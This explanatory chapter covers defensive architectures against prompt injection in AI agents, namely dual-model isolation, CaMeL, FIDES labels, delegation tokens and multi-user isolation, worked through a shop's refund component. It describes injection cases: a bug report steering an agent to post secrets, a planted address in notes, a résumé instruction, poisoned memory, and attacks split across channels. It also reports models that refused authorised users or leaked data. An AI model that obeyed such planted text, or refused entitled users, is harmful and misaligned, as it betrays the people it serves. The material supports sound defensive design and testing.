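Code can compare a $12 fee with a $5 limit, and it can also restrict what an email affects, however the model interprets that email. Several security designs rely on this. Their developers assume, as Dehghantanha advises, that the model may obey any text it reads, and they use code to decide which actions and values that text can affect. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can cause anything the agent could do at a user's request. The assumption is cautious but reasonable, since OpenAI's automated attack system GPT-Red consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

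### The dual-model pattern

The systems of Jacob and colleagues, described earlier, are a variant of a pattern that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In this pattern, a privileged model takes a trusted user's requests, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a controller, an ordinary program, stores that text and carries out the actions.

Suppose an employee of the shop asks such an assistant to summarise the latest refund email.

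1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email but tells the privileged model only that VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller inserts the text on the employee's screen.

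The privileged model receives the employee's request and the variable names, but not the email or its summary. The pattern's only labels are those names, and instead of a policy check it has a single rule that unfiltered output from the quarantined model must not reach the privileged one. Willison makes an exception for an answer that code has confirmed is on a fixed list.

If the controller follows the rule, a hostile email can't choose which tools the assistant uses, though it can still falsify the summary. Willison published the pattern as a proposal, without test results, and called it "pretty bad". The pattern makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake leaks untrusted text to the privileged model.

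He also assumed the user's messages are trustworthy. The refund component's users are customers, so the shop would have to treat its own standing instructions as the trusted request and every customer's message as untrusted data.

### CaMeL adds labels to the values

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of action but not the values the action uses. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. An attacker who can write in that file plants an instruction that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to that address without ever reading it.

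Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model, which must return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
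3. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Fetching an email is always allowed, for example, but sending one requires a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

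Untrusted text can't add a step to the program, and a value derived from that text can't reach an action whose policy requires a trusted value. In the shop, a policy could require every refund to go back to the card that paid for the order, so that no email could redirect the money.

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that prompt injection is not fully solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who receive too many approval requests may start accepting them all.

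### FIDES lets the planner read, at a price

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that chooses its actions one at a time instead of writing a whole program first. Each piece of data has a label that records its confidentiality, meaning who may read it, and its integrity, meaning how far the system trusts its origin. Under the integrity rule, low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. *SPA* (2026) attributes this rule, which is much older than language models, to Biba.

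The privileged model in FIDES is called the planner. It works as follows:

1. The planner starts with the user's request, which counts as trusted.
2. A tool returns data, with a label for each field. If showing a field to the planner would lower the integrity of what it has read so far, code stores the field in a variable and shows only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, ask a quarantined model a question about it, or open it. If the planner opens it, everything the planner does afterwards has the lower label.
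4. Before each tool call, code compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the tool's policy.

The planner may therefore read a stranger's email, but it then loses access to tools that require trusted instructions. Each argument has its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted message text.

An example in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows the check working after the model has been deceived. An agent reads a public bug report that contains a hidden instruction to open a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent obeys and opens the file. But the contents are labeled private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so code blocks the comment.

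Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop secret data from being copied directly to places where outsiders can see it. The proof does not cover what an outsider can infer from the actions the agent chooses, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises the guarantee on this point. The gap matters for a refund component because a customer could learn about the merchant's refund rate just from whether the money arrived, as described earlier.

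### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers judged on inspection not to be real successes. The other columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack. The averages are calculated from the four settings.

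| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

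The paper's main claim about usefulness is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. Its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no protection. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the lead over the checked basic agent doubled to 16%. Both models are old, and the loss might be smaller with a current one.

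The zeros also need careful interpretation. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them, marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The test shows that code reliably enforces correct labels, but not whether a shop's engineer, without a list of attacks, would remember to mark the delivery-instructions box as untrusted.

Willison quotes the claim by CaMeL's developers that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. This too is the developers' own claim about a fixed set of attacks.

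Strict labels do the most damage in banking, the setting most like refunds. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment. Reading the file lowers the integrity of everything that follows, so the check blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. The right action depended on what the data said in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 5% of the office tasks, while in the refund component it always depends on the data.

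### Six patterns for narrower systems

A refund component has one job, so it may not need to be built like a general assistant. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can yet make a general-purpose agent reliably safe, but that a specialised one can be safe by design. They describe six patterns that apply the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

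| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results | Pick a different action from the list, if the text is in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
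| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer; a later step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A quarantined model reads the text; a privileged model handles only references to it | Falsify the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change values that the program processes |
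| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before later steps | Influence the step that reads the message |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications and recommend combining several of them. The applications are worked through on paper, without measurements.

A component that chooses between Approve and Manual Review is already an action selector. This pattern is safe when every action on the list is harmless, whoever requests it. One of the paper's examples is a customer-service chatbot that can retrieve a link to the customer's last order or direct her to the page for changing her password. Someone who manipulates this chatbot gets only what an ordinary request would have produced. Approve is different because it pays the person who wrote the request.

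### Integrity labels in the refund example

FIDES normally uses two integrity levels, but its method also works with more. The shop could use three and assign each value a level according to who could have written it.

| Value | Who could have written it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Fee charged, in the order record | The shop's own software | High |
| Delivery instructions, in the same record | The shopper | Low |
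| Report that a parcel was lost | The merchant's staff | Medium |
| Email asking for a refund | Anyone with an email address | Low |
| Answer of a model that read all four | Any of them | Low |

A value derived from several others takes the lowest of their integrity labels. If the component reads the order record, the merchant's report and the email, its answer is labeled low-integrity even when the email made no difference, because code can't determine which words influenced the model. If the payment service accepts only high-integrity decisions, the component's Approve can't release money by itself, and the claim goes to staff.

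A label can also list the possible writers instead of giving a level. The answer's label would then be {order system, shopper, merchant, customer}. This takes more work to maintain, but if the shop discovers that someone has stolen the merchant's key, it can find every decision the merchant's text could have influenced.

Confidentiality labels combine in the opposite way, so only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, suppose the shop and the merchant may read an internal note about a dispute, while the shop and the customer may read the order record. Only the shop may read a reply based on both, so code would stop the component from sending it to the customer. This prevents a leak even when nobody has attacked the system.

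### How a check can raise one label

If every decision based on an email stays low, the component is useless for automatic refunds. Information-flow control allows exceptions for this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. For the customer who claims a $3 fee, endorsement could work like this:

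1. A quarantined model reads her email and returns the claimed amount, 3, with a low label.
2. Code finds the order through her account login and reads the fee in the payment record, also 3, with a high label.
3. Code compares the two. If they match, it passes on the recorded 3 with its high label. If they don't, the claim goes to Manual Review.
4. Code then applies the $5 limit and the other checks against the shop's records.

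This is safe because the customer controls only whether the two numbers match, so she can't get a high label on a number she chooses. The rest of her email, including her explanation and anything addressed to the model, keeps its low label.

Small changes to the check can make it unreliable. If the code allowed a $2 difference for tax and passed on the claimed amount instead of the recorded one, a customer who had paid $3 could claim $5 and receive it. If the code took the order number from the email without checking the account, a customer could have someone else's fee refunded to her. And if the code compares a merchant's claim only with the merchant's own tracking data, the claim stays medium even if the two match.

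Agreement between two lower sources is also weak evidence. If the merchant and the customer both report a lost parcel, the merchant may be repeating what the customer said.

The only remaining low-integrity input is the model's finding that the customer wants a refund. FIDES can include the data type in the label, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. The exception is reasonable here because a customer is entitled to request her own refund, and a wrong yes can release only a fee that met all the other conditions. The result is the same division of work as in TypeSafe's refund example.

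### When no record can confirm the fact

Costa and colleagues allow this exception because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. The exception would be a mistake if the yes or no were the entire decision, because a dishonest customer would need only a wrong yes.

Suppose the shop also refunds up to $40 for goods that arrive damaged, and the only evidence that a vase was cracked is the customer's description. If the shop enforces its labels strictly, staff must decide every such claim. If it accepts the model's low-integrity Approve, the customer's wording can influence the decision as much as it could without labels. This dilemma comes from the task, not from a fault in FIDES or CaMeL, and it also limited TrustJev's guarantee.

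The choice then depends on cost. Having staff review 5,000 damage claims a year at $3 each costs $15,000. Accepting the model's answers is cheaper if fewer than 375 additional undeserved claims of $40 get through. Review may also prevent fewer losses than the shop hopes, since staff can't see the vase either. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can open more accounts, so the shop would need an annual limit on refunds of this kind.

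Separation still limits the damage in these cases. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that ranks job applicants. If one model reads all the résumés together, an applicant can hide an instruction in hers to reject everyone who worked for a certain company. If a separate model scores each résumé, she can still inflate her own score but can't affect anyone else's. Similarly, a customer whose message reaches only the model handling her own claim may win a refund she doesn't deserve, but she can't approve other claims, change where money goes or read another buyer's complaint.

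Labels also don't show whether a value is true. If the order system records a $12 fee as $3 by mistake, the wrong figure has a high label and passes every check. Labels don't ensure that a decision has good grounds either. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but the descriptions stayed hidden in variables. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. No policy forbade this, because everything the agent had read was trusted.

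### Spreading labels and forgotten ones

Low labels tend to spread. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, once the agent has read an untrusted text, the rest of its run is untrusted unless the developer removes the text. In the AgentDojo tests, one agent requested a list of Slack channels it didn't need, and the reply lowered the agent's label for the rest of the task. A shop that handled all its claims in one conversation could no longer issue automatic refunds after the first email, so it should start a new conversation for each claim.

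Researchers are looking for less drastic rules. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a model's reply and regenerates the reply from those alone, which can justify a better label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each source contributed. Such methods would block fewer legitimate tasks, but an estimate can be wrong, and labels are attractive because code can enforce them without guessing.

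The shop should also not raise an email's label when an injection detector passes it. Costa and colleagues warn that upgrading a document to trusted in this way dilutes the guarantee, and Nasr and colleagues' attackers got past detectors easily.

Somebody also has to write the labels and policies. To connect a new server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and write or choose a policy for it. This is manageable for the shop because it has few data sources. A company with hundreds of tools would need much longer, and would have to revisit the work whenever a tool changed.

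Labeling mistakes can go unnoticed. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, a data source that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and has asked developers whether a stricter default would suit them. If the shop connected its merchant and forgot the label, the merchant's free text would count as trusted, just like the shop's own records.

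Labels can also be too coarse. GitHub's server marks files and reports from private repositories as trusted and those from public ones as untrusted. This is a practical shortcut, but a trusted employee can paste a stranger's text into a private report. ForcedLeak also exploited the difference between where text is stored and who wrote it.

### How far companies use these designs

In an August 2026 SC Media article, an author at the security company Sophos wrote that no mainstream agent harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, and that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed. The harnesses named were Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI.

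The claim about the dual-model pattern was too broad. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced that its Agent Framework included FIDES, with a quarantined model. Developers must switch the feature on, and the framework then hides untrusted results from the main model by default. Microsoft has also worked with GitHub to add FIDES-style labels to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The built-in policies there cover only selected tools from GitHub's own server and none from other servers.

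Microsoft describes both features as experimental, and neither is on by default. The author was therefore close to right in his broader point that companies could not yet rely on these designs in ordinary products. He advises companies to assume that attackers will compromise the model and to limit the damage with measures such as isolated credentials. The evidence that FIDES works comes mainly from Microsoft's own researchers, who tested a research version, not the product. In its announcements, Microsoft explains how to use the features but does not say how many companies use them or how many legitimate tasks the checks block.

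The shop doesn't have to wait for these products, because its refund component leads to a single consequential action. Agent frameworks, by contrast, have to track labels through dozens of tools in an order nobody knows in advance. A programmer could record the origin of each field and have the payment function reject any amount or order number that did not come from the shop's own records.

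## Whose authority should a request carry, and when should the component be split?

A payment function that accepts only order numbers and amounts from the shop's own records can still act on a request from the wrong customer, because someone can quote a stranger's order number. The shop also has to check whether the sender may request a refund on that order.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

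The problem is much older than language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, recounts an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in SYSX, so it had permission to write to any file in that directory.

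The billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output replaced the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users often have good reasons to put output there. Refusing everything in SYSX would obstruct people with legitimate access to it, and refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct until the compiler received its new permission. The compiler then had two sources of authority, the user and the company, and no way to indicate which one it was using for each file.

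Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats", or choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. A user who wants output in a certain file hands the compiler a capability for that file, so she can't name one she has no right to use. (These differ from CaMeL's tags of the same name.)

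The refund component has the same problem as the compiler. It uses one payment credential for everybody, and an order number in an email corresponds to the file name given to the compiler. A command to switch between authorities would not help if the model issued it, because an email could persuade the model to switch to the merchant's authority. Code has to choose the authority from the channel and the login before the model reads anything.

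### Attaching the sender's rights to each request

For the customer with the $3 fee, the shop could do this as follows:

1. She logs in and opens a claim. Code finds her orders through her account.
2. Code creates a permission for this claim alone: one refund of the service fee on her order, at most $5, to the card that paid, valid for one hour.
3. The model reads her message and answers Approve or Manual Review. It never handles the permission.
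4. If the answer is Approve and the other checks succeed, code presents the permission to the payment service, which compares it with the requested refund, pays, and cancels the permission.

The payment service issues a refund only if the sender's rights, the component's rights and the shop's policy all allow it. Here, "sender's rights" means the refunds that a customer's request is allowed to trigger, since no customer has the right to pay herself.

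The component should have as few permissions as possible, a principle called least privilege. In this design it has no standing permission to pay anyone, so a message without a valid claim can't trigger a payment. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes a similar approach that grants permissions for one task and revokes them immediately afterwards. According to the paper, this is awkward for agents with recurring tasks, but each refund is a one-time task.

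Narrow permissions also make records easier to interpret. According to official guidance summarised by Enterprise Security Tech, a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments and still look legitimate in the audit log. If every payment carries a claim's permission, reviewers can see in the log whose request led to it.

A customer who lies about a cracked vase still passes these checks, because she is asking about her own order.

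### Passing authority from one system to another

The permission has to pass between programs, and sometimes between companies. OAuth, the access standard that the Klue attacker exploited, has an extension for this called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to show what it may do. In the shop, the refund service would send the authorisation server two tokens, one identifying the customer and one identifying the refund service. The server would return a third token, for use with the payment service, that names the customer as the person concerned and the refund service as acting for her.

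RFC 8693 calls this delegation and distinguishes it from impersonation, in which the new token makes the refund service look exactly like the customer. Delegation suits the shop better because it lets the payment service apply both parties' limits. But a token that only identifies the two parties doesn't limit the refund to $5 or to a particular order, so the shop also has to add those restrictions.

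A customer who writes from an email address without logging in has no token to exchange. The shop can send her a login link or put the claim in Manual Review.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of working out how to apply such standards to AI agents, and it has no finished guide for companies to follow yet. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a possible project on the subject. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the comments and reviews further feedback as it arrives, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

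NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments, argues that much of what companies need is already available. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and tokens that expire quickly and work for only one service. It also warns that a fixed access key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who obtains the key can use it. The partner merchant in the shop example has such a key. A stolen token would be much less useful if it worked only for a sender who could prove possession of a secret.

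Frontier Model Forum is more doubtful about existing identity systems. It points out that OAuth and similar standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party, whereas a refund component that weighs a merchant's claim against a customer's email involves at least two parties.

### A sender's credential doesn't cover the words it forwards

According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let a system in without showing what it is authorised to do, so security teams must verify on whose behalf an agent acts. A shared component also has to distinguish who sent a request from who wrote it.

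Suppose a merchant may request goodwill payments of up to $50, while a buyer may only reclaim a fee of up to $5. The merchant's software attaches a buyer's complaint to a claim, and something in the complaint leads the model to approve $50. The merchant's credential was genuine and the amount was within the merchant's limit, but the buyer got ten times the most she could have obtained by writing to the shop herself.

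To prevent this, the shop can give forwarded text the sender's rights or the author's, whichever are lower. The merchant's staff would then have to enter the amount of any goodwill payment in their own field, and the complaint could serve only as evidence. If the shop doesn't know who wrote a passage, it should give that passage the lowest rights.

Delegation tokens don't solve this problem. If the merchant uses an agent to file claims, a token can prove that the agent acts for the merchant, but not that nobody has misled the agent. Every token in the chain could be valid, as the customer's session presumably was when Atlas sent Rufus a request to place an order.

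### What happens when one model serves several people

Most language models learn from conversations with a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, first published in April 2026 and later extended to newer models, examine what happens when one model serves several principals, people with their own goals and authority. Each user *i* has an authority level, a private context and a utility Uᵢ, which measures how well an action serves that user. The model should choose the action *a* that maximises

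w₁U₁(*a*) + w₂U₂(*a*) + … + wₙUₙ(*a*),

where the weights *w* give each user's priority. It may choose only among actions that respect two rules. A request from someone with lower authority can't defeat a conflicting one from above, and private information may go only to people whom the access policy lists.

The Muses-Bench benchmark fixes the weights and rules in advance, so it tests whether models follow a stated policy, not whether they find a fair compromise. In the test of conflicting requests, the model selects which users' instructions to follow and then carries them out. In the access test, the model guards an item such as salary data. Authorised users make legitimate requests, while unauthorised users try to obtain the item, in some versions by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role. The table shows some of the 26 models.

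| Model | Selecting the right requests (F1) | Carrying them out | Withholding private data | Serving authorised users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0% | 92.2% | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3% | 93.4% | 98.6% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 89.3% | 99.9% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9% | 79.9% | 77.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 61.2% |

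The last two columns should be read together. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing, but it failed to serve many of the people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served almost all of them, but it had leaked something in 36.3% of cases by the end of the conversation.

The models carried out instructions less reliably when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% with compatible requests and 86.8% with conflicting ones. Several models also protected private data less well as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth.

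When Yang and colleagues removed the other speakers so that each user talked to the model alone, and kept everything else the same, three of the four models they tested leaked more. GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaks in 32% of cases. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less. Yang and colleagues suggest that, for the three models that leaked more, the presence of legitimate users had served as a reminder of the policy. All four models served authorised users better when those users were alone, with GPT-5.2's score on this measure rising from 60.3% to 99.5%.

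The protected data was still in the model's context throughout, so giving each customer a private conversation does not replace keeping unneeded data, such as the merchant's sales figures, out of that context.

Telling the model who each user was did not reliably help either. Yang and colleagues gave the same four models a list of users' authenticated identities and authority levels, with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B's accuracy in carrying out instructions rose by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 5.8 points, and the changes for the other two were small enough to be due to chance. The users were simulated and the models wrote full replies, so a component that chooses between two answers might behave differently.

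### Isolated contexts with checks in code

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, use Muses-Bench to test a system that takes decisions about authority away from the model. It has four parts:

- a gatekeeper, in ordinary code, records what each user may see;
- a mediator, which is a language model, writes a short plan for each user based on those permissions;
- a separate worker, also a language model, answers each user in a context that contains no other user's conversation;
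- a checker, in ordinary code, searches each reply for protected words and replaces the reply with a refusal if the user may not see them.

The table compares it with one model in a shared context. The third column shows how well the isolated workers protected private data before the checker examined their replies.

| Model | Withholding data: shared context | Withholding data: isolated workers | Withholding data: with checker | Serving authorised users: shared, then Harness-MU |
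|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6% | 93.2% | 100% | 59.7%, 98.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 71.5%, 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 93.9% | 100% | 69.7%, 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 25.7%, 58.9% |

Isolation alone barely improved privacy, probably because the workers' prompts repeated parts of the protected material. Fan and colleagues mention this repetition as a cause of extra cost. The perfect score came from the checker and was nearly guaranteed, because the checker blocks the same strings that the privacy measure counts. A reply that spelled out a number or paraphrased a secret could pass both. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised leaks may evade a search for words.

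The improvement for authorised users is more informative. Each worker knew whether its user had permission, and no attacker was arguing in the same conversation. The experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

Harness-MU also handled conflicting instructions better on all four models. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy rose from 30.9% to 78.1%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 87.0% to 97.4%. Part of this gain came from a loop in which code reported broken formatting rules back to the model, using the same checks that produced the score. Harness-MU also has the advantage that it can write a different reply to each user, which wouldn't resolve a dispute at the shop because a contested refund has one outcome for both the merchant and the customer.

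With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a case took considerably more computation, about 51 model calls instead of six and 151,600 tokens instead of 29,800. It still finished slightly sooner, in 131 seconds instead of 148, because the workers ran at the same time.

### Memory, caches and conversation history

Fresh contexts don't separate senders if something else carries text from one claim to the next. The most obvious example is conversation history. If the component handles all of a day's claims in one conversation, an instruction in the first email is still in its context when it reads the last.

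Some agents save notes for later use, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can act on a false note long after the original source has gone. Suppose the component saves a summary of each claim, and one customer writes that the shop now pre-approves all refunds for damaged parcels. The summary could make her statement look like the shop's own record of its policy. Later customers would benefit, and staff would find nothing in their emails to explain why. The shop can avoid this by storing facts from its records instead of summaries, and by letting only an administrator save anything that applies to more than one customer.

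Caches, which save earlier answers so that the system doesn't have to compute them again, need similar care. If the shop looked up saved answers by the text of the email alone, two customers who sent the same words would get the same decision, even if one had paid $3 and the other $12. The lookup has to include the customer, the order, the facts on record and the version of the policy. A saved Approve should also never make an old permission valid again.

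If a shop shows the component earlier approvals as examples, or uses them to train its next version, an attacker who wins one undeserved refund could also influence how the component treats similar claims later. There seems to be little research on how often any of this happens in shared decision components, so the shop would have to test its own system.

### Four ways to arrange the refund component

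The shop has four main options. It can put all senders in one shared context, or use one model with a fresh context and a separate policy for each sender. It can also run separate deployments of the same model with different rights, or use a different model for each sender. The table compares them.

| Arrangement | Attack paths that disappear | Attack paths that remain | Upkeep, consistency and oversight |
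|---|---|---|---|
| One shared context | None | Any sender's text can affect any claim and reach every right the component has | One policy and one log, but staff can't easily tell which text caused a decision |
| One model, fresh context and policy per sender | Text moving between claims through the conversation; use of another sender's rights, if code checks them | Attacks on the sender's own claim; shared memory and caches; mistakes in the code that assigns rights | One model to test, several policies to keep in step, one log sorted by sender |
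| Separate deployments with different rights | The same, plus access to any right that a deployment's credential lacks | Attacks within each deployment's rights; a wording that works on one deployment probably works on the others | Several credentials, configurations and logs; a shared record of refunds to catch duplicates |
| Separate models | The same, if each model has its own rights, plus wordings that deceive only one model | Wordings that deceive several models; attacks on the weakest model | Several models to test, calibrate and update; the same claim may get different answers |

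The only advantage of the shared context is its simplicity. A fresh context for every claim costs little more, because the shop has to resend the policy each time but no longer sends other people's messages. With a disputed order, the merchant's text and the customer's text would still share a context. To avoid this, separate runs can extract the facts from each text, and code or a member of staff can compare them.

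Separate deployments can limit losses when senders have different rights. Suppose attackers send 40 customer emails in a month that each trick the component into making a payment. If the component's credential allows $50 payments and the code that assigns rights has a bug, the shop could lose $2,000. If customer emails go to a separate deployment with a credential limited to $5 payments, the shop would lose at most $200, even if that code has a bug.

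Splitting can introduce new errors. A customer could claim her $3 by email while the merchant claims the same $3 for her. If each deployment checks only its own log, the shop pays twice. When the shop raises its limit from $5 to $8, someone has to update every deployment. Any deployment they miss would treat the same claim differently, and customers might notice which route is more generous. Both problems shrink if all the deployments share one payment record and one limits file.

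Deployments of the same model share its weaknesses because they use the same weights, the numbers that training produced. Separate rights limit the damage a successful wording can do, but they don't make it less likely to succeed. Using different models might, but less than one would hope, since the universal suffix that defeated Jev, described earlier, came from a different model. Different models can also make the same errors without an attack, as when other language models repeated most of Jev's confident mistakes.

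For a shop of this size, the best starting point is probably one model with a fresh context for each claim, plus a separate deployment for the merchant if the merchant can request $50. Separate models would triple the testing for an uncertain gain. A company whose internal system can move thousands of dollars has a stronger reason to split the component, and could do so before connecting any outsider.

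### When should a person approve?

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input (A);
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data (B);
- it can change something or communicate with the outside (C).

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, Meta requires human approval or another reliable means of validation.

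A refund component that reads emails, consults order records and releases money has all three properties. The shop could remove A by deciding routine claims from menu choices and order records, or remove C by letting the component only recommend refunds. It could also divide the work as in TypeSafe's refund example, so that the model outputs only whether the customer wants a refund. A yes from the model still contributes to a payment, so this design depends on the code's checks being the "reliable means of validation".

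The rule also shows when splitting the component helps. A single session that reads a customer's email and the merchant's private figures combines untrusted input (A) with private data (B), while two sessions can keep them apart. In one of Meta's examples, a coding agent filters its data by who wrote it. The same filter in the shop would keep out the delivery instructions because the customer wrote them, even though the order system sends them.

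But the rule is coarse, giving the same result for one untrusted sender as for fifty, and for a $3 payment as for a $3,000 one. A diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every combination of two properties "Safe", a stronger claim than Meta makes. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against excessive privileges, an agent's ordinary mistakes or less serious results of injection, and that designs that follow it can still fail.

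Critics focus on human approval. Evoke Security (2025), a vendor, calls the rule a good starting point but objects that approval shifts the burden to users, an approach it says is known to fail. NIST compares the problem to attacks that flood people with login requests until they accept one without thinking. The Frontier Model Forum says some forms of approval may create only an illusion of oversight.

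Cost is another reason to use approval selectively. If a review costs the shop $3 and prevents a loss of at most $5, it pays for itself only when staff would stop more than 60% of the claims they see. For a $50 goodwill payment, the threshold is 6%. The shop should therefore let code handle the small fees and have staff review only larger payments and claims that don't match the records.

### How to test the choice

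The shop can compare the arrangements by running the same cases through each. Yang and colleagues' access test is a useful model. It tests three ways of marking who said what, each without an attack and under three different attacks, and measures both leaks and failures to serve authorised users. It doesn't cover combinations of channels, so the shop would have to add those. The table sets out a possible plan.

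| Test | What the shop does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each channel alone | Puts attacks in emails, merchant claims and delivery instructions, one channel at a time | An undeserved Approve |
| Pairs of channels | Divides one attack between two channels, or plants text in one claim and then submits another sender's claim | An undeserved Approve on either claim |
| Repeated attempts | Lets a tester revise each attack up to 20 times | At least one success |
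| Honest requests | Sends ordinary, unusual and badly written claims through every channel | A valid claim sent to Manual Review, or a wrong payment |

Pairs of inputs need their own tests because two harmless-looking texts can work together. The delivery instructions might say that the finance team will confirm the refund by email, and the email might then supply the confirmation. Suppose the delivery instructions alone succeed in 0.5% of tests and the email alone in 1%. If they worked independently, at least one would succeed in about 1.5% of tests of the pair. A success rate of 8% would show that the component is combining them, which separate tests could not reveal.

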